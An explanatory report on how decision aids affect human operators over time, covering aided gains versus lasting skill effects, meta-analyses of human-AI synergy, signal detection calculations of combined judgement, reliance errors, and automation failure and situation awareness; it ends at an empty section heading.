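# Human-machine teaming: how decision aids strengthen or weaken human performance over time

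## What is a decision aid, and how can its effect on people be measured over time?

Human-machine teaming is the joint work of a person and a machine on the same task, and also the field that studies such work. The machine is often a decision aid, which is a system that selects, summarises, flags, predicts or recommends while a person keeps some part in the decision. The operator is the person who works with the aid and acts on its output, such as a pilot, clinician, analyst or controller. For example, a radiologist who reads mammograms with software that outlines suspicious areas is an operator, since she still decides whether to call the patient back. An engineer in an electricity grid control room is also an operator if, after a storm, she sees a short list of probable faults instead of several hundred alarms and must decide which lines to switch.

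A radiologist whose aid outlines areas of an image and an engineer whose aid lists faults may both decide better with the aid than without it. They may also use it for years, and years of work change what people know. A radiologist who looks first at the outlined areas gets different practice from one who searches the whole image. An engineer who reads the list of faults seldom has to work out from raw alarms what went wrong. A score taken while the aid is running cannot show whether such changes leave people better or worse at their jobs.

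The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which a committee of researchers wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, argues for treating the person and the system as one team, because designers then have to think about how each depends on the other. The committee judged that the team would outperform its members only if people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and take control in time. All of this depends on what the operator knows, and the committee listed poor awareness of the situation and a decline in manual skills among the known problems with automation.

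### The parts of a decision that an aid can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage wholly, partly or not at all, so a system may interpret data with hardly any human help but leave every choice to a person.

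In a grid control room, meters gather information by reporting voltages and breaker positions, and software interprets it, for example by tracing three hundred alarms to one failed transformer. Other programs might recommend which breaker to open, or open it themselves. Mammography software can likewise fetch the patient's earlier images, outline and score a suspicious area, recommend a recall, or send the appointment letter. A system that does all of this with no person involved is not a decision aid.

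Automated summaries belong to the gathering and interpreting stages. They can influence a decision more than they appear to. The operator still chooses and acts, but an operator who reads only the summary is relying on facts the software selected.

The stage also matters for skill. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so it also changes which skills people practise. The engineer with the grouped alarms still practises choosing a breaker, but gets little practice in diagnosis. A test that supplied the diagnosis and asked only for the right breaker could miss the loss of diagnostic skill entirely. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using a tool to do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. People do it whenever they write a shopping list, and it need not do harm.

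### Where the goal of extending human capacity came from

Before personal computers existed, Licklider (1960) hoped that computers would make people more capable. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he imagined a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work between decisions. When he recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, which included finding, converting and plotting data. Once he calculated for several hours to make six experiments comparable, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

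Licklider contrasted this partnership with some existing systems, in which operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate. The people left in these systems, he wrote, were "there more to help than to be helped". He also expected people to handle very improbable situations, which he ranked among the operator's most important functions. Operators may seldom use the skills this requires once a machine handles the ordinary cases.

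His argument assumes that routine work can be separated from thinking without loss. That is easy to believe for an experienced scientist plotting graphs. For a trainee radiologist, reading the hundredth normal mammogram is also routine, but it may be part of how she learns what normal looks like.

Two years later, Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the goal the name it still has, augmentation. He defined it as an increase in what a person can understand and do when facing a complex problem, including better and faster comprehension as well as better and faster solutions. He listed four means: artifacts (physical tools, including computers), language (the concepts and symbols people think with), methodology (their procedures and strategies), and the training that makes the other three usable. His example is an architect who designs a building at a screen with the help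 of a computer "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also passes knowledge from one person to another, because the architect can store the finished design on tape, together with the thinking behind it, for another architect to explore and annotate.

Engelbart located the amplified intelligence in the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. He disclaimed any attempt to raise native intelligence, and he did not promise that a person could do more alone. If the computer clerk broke down, the architect might perform no better than before having it, or worse, and augmentation would still have succeeded on Engelbart's terms. The person's comprehension and training could outlast the tool, but whether they do is a separate, empirical question.

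Licklider's and Engelbart's original views are closer than later writers have tended to suggest. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of the field, presents Licklider as wanting a colleague and Engelbart as wanting a tool. It connects this split to a current dispute in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects talk of machine "teammates" in favour of powerful tools under human control. Licklider did compare the machine to a colleague, but he gave it a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which is close to a clerk's role. Using the phrase "human-machine team" doesn't require taking a side in the dispute, because it can simply mean the operator and the aid considered together.

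For studying long-term effects, a more useful distinction is between tools that do the work and tools that leave their users more capable. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) contrasts "expert machines", which give a conclusion and then justify it, with tools for human reasoning, which might supply evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis. Koon suggests that the latter could permanently change people's reasoning abilities, but presents this as a possibility, not a finding. In mammography, for example, one program might print "recall", while another might have the radiologist mark the image herself and then show her where its reading differs from hers. Radiologists using the two programs might score equally well this year but differ considerably in skill after five years. It would be risky to predict from the design alone which group would be more skilled, since people can learn from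 seeing good answers and can also click through questions without thinking.

### Measuring what the aid leaves behind

Suppose an operator gets 60 of 100 test cases right before an aid arrives and 80 right with it. After a year her employer switches the aid off, and she gets 58 right on an equally hard test. A comparable colleague, who also started at 60, spent the year practising the same work without the aid and now gets 70.

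| | Start, no aid | With the aid | After a year, no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who had the aid | 60 | 80 | 58 |
| Colleague who never had it | 60 | – | 70 |

The score of 80 measures aided performance, which is how well the person and the aid do together. The other scores measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does with the aid switched off. The 58 comes from a withdrawal test, which measures unaided performance after the aid has been removed.

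Two measures of a decision aid's effect are easy to confuse. The aided gain is a person's performance with the aid minus their unaided performance before they had it, here 80 − 60 = 20. The lasting effect is unaided performance after a period with the aid minus the unaided performance of comparable people who never had it, here 58 − 70 = −12. The two results are compatible because the first measures a change in performance while using the aid and the second measures a difference in performance without it.

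The lasting effect also has an inner structure. Since both people started at 60, it equals the operator's own change minus her colleague's:

(58 − 60) − (70 − 60) = −2 − 10 = −12

Two of the twelve points are deskilling, the loss of a skill the person once had. The other ten are missed learning, a failure to acquire skill that practice without the aid would have built. Some medical educators call this never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses that word and adds "mis-skilling", the acquisition of a flawed skill that passes for real learning. It also mentions a second-year resident (a doctor in specialist training) who struggled to explain the reasoning in their flawless AI-generated note. A supervisor could not tell from the note alone whether the resident had lost that reasoning or never had it.

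The proportions depend on career stage. If the colleague's skill had already levelled off at 60, the lasting effect would be −2, all of it deskilling. A beginner who rises from 20 to 40 with an aid has lost no skill, but she ends up 30 points behind comparable beginners who reach 70 without one.

A before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead. A researcher who tested only the operator who had the aid would find a fall from 60 to 58 and might conclude that the year had done almost no harm. If the operator had finished at 65, the researcher would have reported an improvement, even though she was still 5 points behind her colleague. The comparison can also hide a benefit. If serious faults had become rare that year, everyone might have got out of practice and the colleague might have fallen from 60 to 50. The operator's 58 would then mean a lasting effect of plus 8.

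The safest way to get comparable groups is to assign the aid at random, because people who volunteer for a new tool may be keener than the rest, or weaker and in need of help. Someone who gets about 60 per cent of cases right will typically score about 5 points above or below her true level on a 100-case test through luck in the cases alone. Researchers therefore can't distinguish a 2-point fall in one person's score from chance, and have to compare groups. The timing of the withdrawal test also affects the result. On the first day without the aid, an operator may do worse only because the screen is unfamiliar, while a month later she may have relearned much of what she had lost.

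The aided gain has a similar weakness, because it also compares a person with her own past. If the operator scored 80 in her first week with the aid, the 20-point gain is probably almost all due to the aid. If she scored 80 at the end of the year, her colleague had by then reached 70 without help, so the advantage of the aid is 10 points.

An aid can be worth using even if its lasting effect is negative. The operator scores 80 with the aid and 58 without it, while her colleague scores 70. If the aid is unavailable in a fraction *f* of cases and these scores don't change, the operator averages 80 − 22*f*, which drops below 70 only when *f* exceeds about 45 per cent. Few employers would keep a tool that unreliable. But the average gives equal weight to all cases, and an aid may well fail in the unusual situations where mistakes do the most harm. Operators also need their own skill to notice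 when a working aid is wrong.

### Synergy, reliance and a confusing word

These scores don't measure how well the aid performs alone. Synergy means that the person using the aid does better than either the person or the aid alone. In the example, the operator's aided score of 80 shows synergy if the aid alone would get 75 cases right. If the aid alone would get 85, the aided gain is still 20 but there is no synergy, and the employer would have had more correct answers by using the aid alone.

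Suppose an aid is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If the operator overrules it in 9 of those 85 cases and in 4 of the 15 where it is wrong, she gets 76 + 4 = 80 answers right. The 9 cases are under-reliance, which means ignoring an aid when it is right. The 11 wrong answers she accepted are over-reliance, which means following an aid when it is wrong. Telling her to trust the aid more would reduce under-reliance but probably increase over-reliance. To reduce both, she has to tell good advice from bad, which takes knowledge of the task or of the aid's weaknesses.

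Researchers have no settled term for a better score with the aid switched on, which this report calls an aided gain. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), call it "human augmentation" when a person with an AI system does better than the person alone. Its successor, the self-updating meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026), keeps the term. In that sense, the aid augmented the operator in the example by 20 points, even though she ended the same year 12 points behind her colleague. This report uses "augmentation" only in Engelbart's sense.

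## When does a person with an aid do better than either alone?

On average, people with an aid do better than people without one, but worse than the better of the person or the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this by pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

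People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an aid did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the person or the AI (interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gain over unaided people may be somewhat inflated, because there were signs that journals favour experiments that show one. There were no such signs for the second comparison.

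These averages cover very different results, as the figures for synergy show:

| Type of experiment | Person with AI minus the better one alone (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People chose from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person alone beat the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

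The estimate for creating content rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the estimate for choosing. The results differ much more clearly by whether the person or the AI was better alone. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. People classified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but the pooled data don't test this directly.

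In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few for a firm estimate. The negative average therefore describes one common arrangement, in which both judge the whole case and the person makes the final decision.

### Have stronger systems changed the result?

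Most of those experiments used AI from before the spread of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The same authors' *AutoAnalysis* covers experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 run had similar results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61, from 1,955 effect sizes), but fell short of whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52, from the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone). Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the machine divided the work, but this finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

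Medicine has some of the most direct tests. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, tabulates three randomised studies that scored physicians alone, physicians with AI, and the AI alone:

| Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing treatment and next steps, 92 physicians, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
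| Listing the right diagnosis among ten, 20 physicians, PaLM 2 (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first study, physicians had access to a system that scored 18 points higher than they did alone, but it raised their scores by only 2 points. In the second, physicians gained almost all of the improvement available. None of the three studies shows synergy, in which a person with an aid does better than either alone.

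The four 2026 studies in the same table used later models, including OpenAI's o1, which scored 89 per cent on a test of treatment decisions where physicians scored 34 per cent. These studies show that the models have improved, but they list scores only for physicians and AI separately, so they don't show how well physicians would do with the models' help.

Reviews of clinical studies mostly find that decision aids improve performance, but modestly. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a pooled gain of 0.20 over unaided physicians, from 15 studies with 498 physicians. But a later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), reports prediction intervals that include zero. These intervals estimate the range of results in new settings, so a hospital that adopts such a system might see no benefit.

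### Why two judges can beat the better one

Combining two judges can help because they make different mistakes. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, can be used to calculate how much it helps. Suppose a judge looks at a scan and forms an impression of how strongly it suggests a tumour. Impressions vary even between scans of the same kind, so those from scans with a tumour form one bell curve and those from healthy scans form another that overlaps it. The judge's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If half the scans show a tumour and the judge favours neither answer, a judge with a sensitivity of 1.0 is right 69 per cent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.0 is right 84 per cent of the time.

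Let the operator have a sensitivity of 1.0 and the aid 2.0, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that the operator's error on a scan gives no clue to the aid's. Now add their impressions together, with weight *a* for the operator and *b* for the aid. The centres of the combined curves are 1.0*a* + 2.0*b* apart. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined standard deviation is only √(*a*² + *b*²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the combined sensitivity, which is highest when each judge's weight is proportional to their sensitivity. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it is:

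(1 × 1.0 + 2 × 2.0) / √(1² + 2²) = 5/√5 = √(1.0² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.24

This corresponds to 87 per cent correct answers, 3 points more than the aid gets alone. Adding the person's judgement helps slightly, even though the person is less accurate than the aid.

The gain shrinks when the judges' errors are correlated. An operator and an aid that look at the same blurred image may both mistake the same shadow for a tumour. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their sensitivities, the best combined sensitivity is:

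√[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

For sensitivities of 1.0 and 2.0, it works out as follows:

| Correlation of errors | Best combined sensitivity | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 86.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 84.1% |

When the operator's errors and the aid's correlate at 0.5, the gain disappears because her impression no longer adds anything to the aid's. At higher correlations the formula produces a gain again, but only by giving her impression a negative weight. Her impression then serves as a measure of the shared error and is subtracted from the aid's. People don't normally use their own opinions this way. Two equally good judges gain more by combining their judgments. If each has a sensitivity of 2.0, together they can reach 2.83 when their errors are independent and 2.31 when their errors correlate at 0.5.

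An operator who is much weaker than her aid can add only a little, and only if most of her errors are ones the aid doesn't make. This alone makes it hard to outperform a very good aid, even for someone who uses it perfectly.

### How much of the gain people collect

People don't use aids perfectly. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked adults to decide whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour. In half the main trials, an aid gave its answer first, with a number showing how strong its evidence was. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, and after every image the screen showed whether their answer was correct.

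In the first of three experiments, participants working alone recognised 82 per cent of the orange images and mistook 14 per cent of the blue ones for orange. With the aid, they recognised 90 per cent and mistook 10 per cent. The aid alone would have recognised 93 per cent and mistaken 7 per cent, so participants would have done better by copying it every time. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, rose by about 0.5 with the aid. Combining their judgements with the aid's in the best possible way would have raised it by about 1.5.

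In a second experiment, removing the number that showed the strength of the aid's evidence made no clear difference, which suggests that participants had made little use of it. In a third, participants gained points for right answers and lost them for wrong ones, and they again fell far short of the best combination. The difficulty doesn't seem to extend to all advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgments considerably more efficiently than people with aids did.

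In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 participants, giving some more reliable aids than others and some harder tasks. Participants fell furthest short of optimal use of the aid when it was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely more on the aid in both situations, and the researchers conclude that participants did not increase their reliance enough.

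An operator who always gives her own impression and the aid's equal weight can do worse than the aid alone. If both have a sensitivity of 2.0, equal weights are ideal. If a harder task then lowers her sensitivity to 1.0 and she gets a better aid with a sensitivity of 3.0, the best combination would reach 3.16, but equal weights give only (1.0 + 3.0)/√2, or 2.83.

On some tasks, people with an aid do better than either alone. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes detection experiments with simulated aids of different quality. Unaided participants averaged 80 per cent. In one of the experiments, participants averaged 87 per cent with an aid that was right only half the time and 97 per cent with one that was right 95 per cent of the time. People with aids beat both unaided people and the aid at every level of aid accuracy tested, possibly because a suggestion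 about where to look is easier to check than a bare verdict such as "orange".

### Two ways of losing the gain

Over-reliance and under-reliance each cost an operator part of the available gain. Her score follows from the aid's:

score with the aid = aid's own score + wrong advice corrected − right advice rejected

For the operator in the earlier example, this is 85 + 4 − 9 = 80. If she had corrected all 15 of the aid's errors but still rejected 9 pieces of good advice, she would have scored 91. An interface that makes people hesitate before accepting advice may reduce over-reliance but leave under-reliance unchanged or make it worse.

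The more accurate the aid, the more selective the operator has to be about overriding it. If an aid is right in 85 of 100 cases, an operator who corrects a third of its errors gains 5 right answers, so the team does worse than the aid alone only if she rejects more than 5 of the 85 right answers. If the aid is right in 98 cases, correcting half of its errors gains only one, so rejecting two right answers leaves the team worse off than the aid alone. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was stronger than the person.

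People can also reach the same score through opposite habits. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports a face-matching experiment in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Eight participants over-relied on the system, accepting every decision, and so scored 95 per cent. Another eight under-relied on it, correcting both of its errors but also overturning two of its right answers, and got the same score. The average participant did no better than the system, though 37 people did. Participants who at least matched the system had also been more accurate without it than those who scored below it (85.7 per cent against 79.2), which fits the idea that skill at the task helps people decide when to overrule. However, luck must have affected the results,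 because there were only two errors to catch.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives several reasons why people reject advice from a system they know to be better. People who are legally and morally responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it. People also tend to underestimate the system even after seeing its accuracy figures, and they may dismiss advice from a machine when they would accept the same advice from a person.

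All these scores come from short periods of use. Bartlett and McCarley's sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and *AutoAnalysis* warns that its estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill. People might use an aid better with experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, but the evidence was tentative. Feedback alone isn't enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants received it after every image and still did worse than the aid. A single session can't show whether months of feedback would help more.

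### Should the machine decide alone?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that *JAMA* published in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors argue for removing physicians from medical decisions where their involvement makes a better AI's results worse. They say that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is better than the two together, so a physician who checks its work is likely to make the results worse. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and physicians lose skill.

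*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a 302-case subset. It describes a randomised trial in which diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the subject, as Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

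The comparisons with unaided physicians support only the first step of the argument. The insulin trial, for instance, shows that an AI can beat standard care, but it had no group in which clinicians used the same AI. The claim that physicians make AI worse depends on studies of combinations, and in most of those the person saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. Other arrangements may do better. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and one LLM were more accurate than those of either alone. An organisation could also collect the two judgments separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that the clinician would not have to decide how far to trust the machine in each case.

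Defenders of human involvement reply that people may know things the machine doesn't. A grid engineer may know that a repair crew is working on a line when no one has entered this in the software. A physician may notice that a patient is playing down his pain. Such knowledge makes a person's errors less like the machine's and can justify overruling a machine that is better on average.

Most experiments leave little room for this advantage, because the person and the machine see the same picture or read the same case description. The medical trials used prepared cases, with the relevant facts already selected and written down. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a BMJ article, accepts that AI alone can beat people who use it on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical work. The article also uses the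 example of chess, where programs alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs by 2017. Chess has the same limitation as the experiments, because both players can see the whole board.

Human knowledge that the system lacks helps only if the operator uses it to correct more errors than she introduces, and she may not have any. The advantage also disappears if someone can enter the missing fact into the system. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, insists that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them. His question is about what patients may prefer, and the answer wouldn't show which arrangement would keep more of them alive.

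Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents rare and very harmful mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, two of which each do as much harm as 100 ordinary errors. The total harm is equivalent to 48 + 200 = 248 ordinary errors. If an operator raises the number of errors to 70 but prevents one of the two very harmful ones, the total falls to 69 + 100 = 169.

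*The human-machine paradox* (Zanardelli, 2025) simulated the economics of using a person, a machine, or both. Machines alone did best on easy and moderate tasks. On difficult tasks the combination could do best, and when errors were very costly this held even if the machine was better than the person throughout. But the combination won only in runs that assumed a bonus for working together, which multiplied the pair's performance by up to two. In runs that averaged the two performances, the combination was often the worst choice. The simulation shows how much a bonus would be worth, but it doesn't test whether a real team would have one.

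### Evidence that would decide the matter

In a yes-or-no task, an operator who overrules the machine either corrects an error or introduces one. If all errors are equally bad, she improves on the machine exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. If some errors are worse than others, the threshold changes. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. A radiologist who recalls women the machine would have cleared then does more good than harm if more than one in 21 of them has cancer.

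Hospitals and other employers could count overrides in their own records, provided they find out the correct answer in each case. This is easier for some overrides than for others. A biopsy soon shows whether a recall was justified, but if a radiologist cancels a recall that the machine recommended, a missed cancer may take years to appear.

A trial would give a clearer answer. Researchers could take cases as they arrive in ordinary practice, assign them at random to the machine alone or to an operator with the machine, and give the operators their usual access to patients, colleagues and telephones. To test whether it matters that operators know things the machine doesn't, they could restrict a third group of operators to the information the machine receives. If operators with full access did better than the machine alone and the restricted group didn't, that would be good evidence for keeping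 humans involved. If neither group did better, there would be a strong case for letting the machine decide in that task.

Such a trial would have to be large. If a disastrous error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 500 cases has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none, and it could not then show whether people prevent such errors. It would also need to be repeated after operators had used the machine for some time, because they might learn where it goes wrong, or lose the skill that let them notice its mistakes.

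## Why do people struggle to take over when automation fails?

Automation usually takes over the routine parts of a job first. People keep the rare, difficult cases but lose the everyday practice that would have prepared them for these. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about process plants such as power stations, with further examples from aircraft cockpits.

In her account, the trouble starts with how engineers divide the work. An engineer who regards operators as unreliable automates everything he can and leaves them the tasks he couldn't automate, so those tasks aren't chosen to suit people. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

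### Skill, knowledge and the current picture

Taking manual control of a plant requires practice. An experienced operator moves it to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may control the plant like a novice. When the output swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction. He also needs more skill than normal operation requires, because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong.

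The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves to invent a response to a fault no one has seen before. Bainbridge noted that people recall best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her time, and she feared that these plants were "riding on their skills". Those operators might lose skills they no longer used, and their successors, who had never run a plant by hand, might never develop them.

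Finally, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, which Bainbridge called "working storage". It consists more of conclusions and predictions than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over at once can't do that. Drivers of automated cars face the same problem. In a driving simulator, people could take back control within a couple of seconds, but those who got five seconds' warning of an obstacle braked more often, and had less time to check their blind spots, than those who got seven.

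Skill and knowledge fade over months or years, but people can lose track of the current situation after a few minutes of not following events. An afternoon-long laboratory experiment can therefore test only the part of Bainbridge's argument about losing track of the situation. Testing the rest requires following people for much longer, for example by studying pilots' manual flying over time. Her argument also depends on how often people have to step in. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

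### What situation awareness means and how researchers measure it

Bainbridge's working storage is close to what researchers now call situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what comes next. In a grid control room, an engineer at the first level sees that two breakers are open. At the second, she understands that one failed transformer explains both and that a single line now carries the load. At the third, she foresees that this line will overload when demand rises in the evening.

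A person can see a number correctly and still misunderstand it. Endsley includes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on approach to Strasbourg in a list of accidents involving automation. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is a little under 900 feet per minute, so the mistake would have made the aircraft descend almost four times as fast as they intended.

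Researchers often measure situation awareness with a freeze probe. They stop a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions about each level of awareness, such as which breakers are open, why they opened and which line will overload first. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

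SAGAT can understate awareness because it partly tests memory. An engineer who knows exactly where to look up a voltage may not remember the number when the screen goes blank. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2022) reports three experiments with a traffic-control simulator in which people who performed well and made good decisions had unusually low SAGAT scores. It recommends judging awareness from the decisions themselves. But decisions can overstate awareness, because an operator who follows a reliable aid can make good ones without understanding the situation.

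### What happened when a navigation aid failed

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored specialist knowledge. They varied how much control the person kept. The possible levels range from doing everything by hand, through systems that offer options or act unless the person objects, to systems that act alone. When the expert system failed, the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

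In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and they generally lost more when more of the task was automated. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone given a route, for example, can accept it without comparing the alternatives and learning where they lead, which they would have to do if they planned it themselves. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory experiments, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves.

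Neither distraction nor overload easily explains the result, because participants had no second task and the workload they reported didn't vary with the degree of automation. This supports low awareness as the explanation, but low awareness and slow decisions could still go together for other reasons. The participants were students, and professional navigators might have recovered faster.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

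Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the view that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works and makes performance worse when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is higher when a machine does more of the work within a stage of the decision, or takes over a later stage.

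Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that members of the group published in 2014. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, and ranked them again by results, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it in the simplest case, one takes every pair of conditions, subtracts the pairs in which the more automated condition scored lower from those in which it scored higher, and divides by the number of pairs. With three conditions there are three pairs. If the more automated condition scored higher in two and lower in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The averages were:

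| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of eleven, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Since tau depends only on rank order, these averages show the direction of each effect but not its size. A tau of −0.34 could mean that operators were seconds slower or that they lost control entirely.

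The researchers also looked for a point at which more automation makes performance after a failure sharply worse, and placed it between software that interprets information and software that chooses the action. Among the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and the researchers chose the boundary after seeing the data. The idea is plausible, because a person who has to choose an action has a reason to stay informed, but it still needs a test designed for the purpose.

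*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. This result fits the idea, but it concerns monitoring and doesn't show how the pilots would have coped if the computer had failed.

Whether to accept the trade-off depends partly on how often the automation fails. Suppose that a higher degree of automation brings a benefit *g* in every routine case and does extra harm *c* in every failure. It is worth having if failures make up less than *g*/(*g* + *c*) of all cases. With a benefit of 1 and extra harm of 200, the limit is one failure in 201 cases. Better reliability makes failures rarer, but it can also raise *c*, because operators get less practice at handling them. If failures become half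 as frequent but each does three times as much harm, the total harm from failures rises by half.

### The dispute over expert operators

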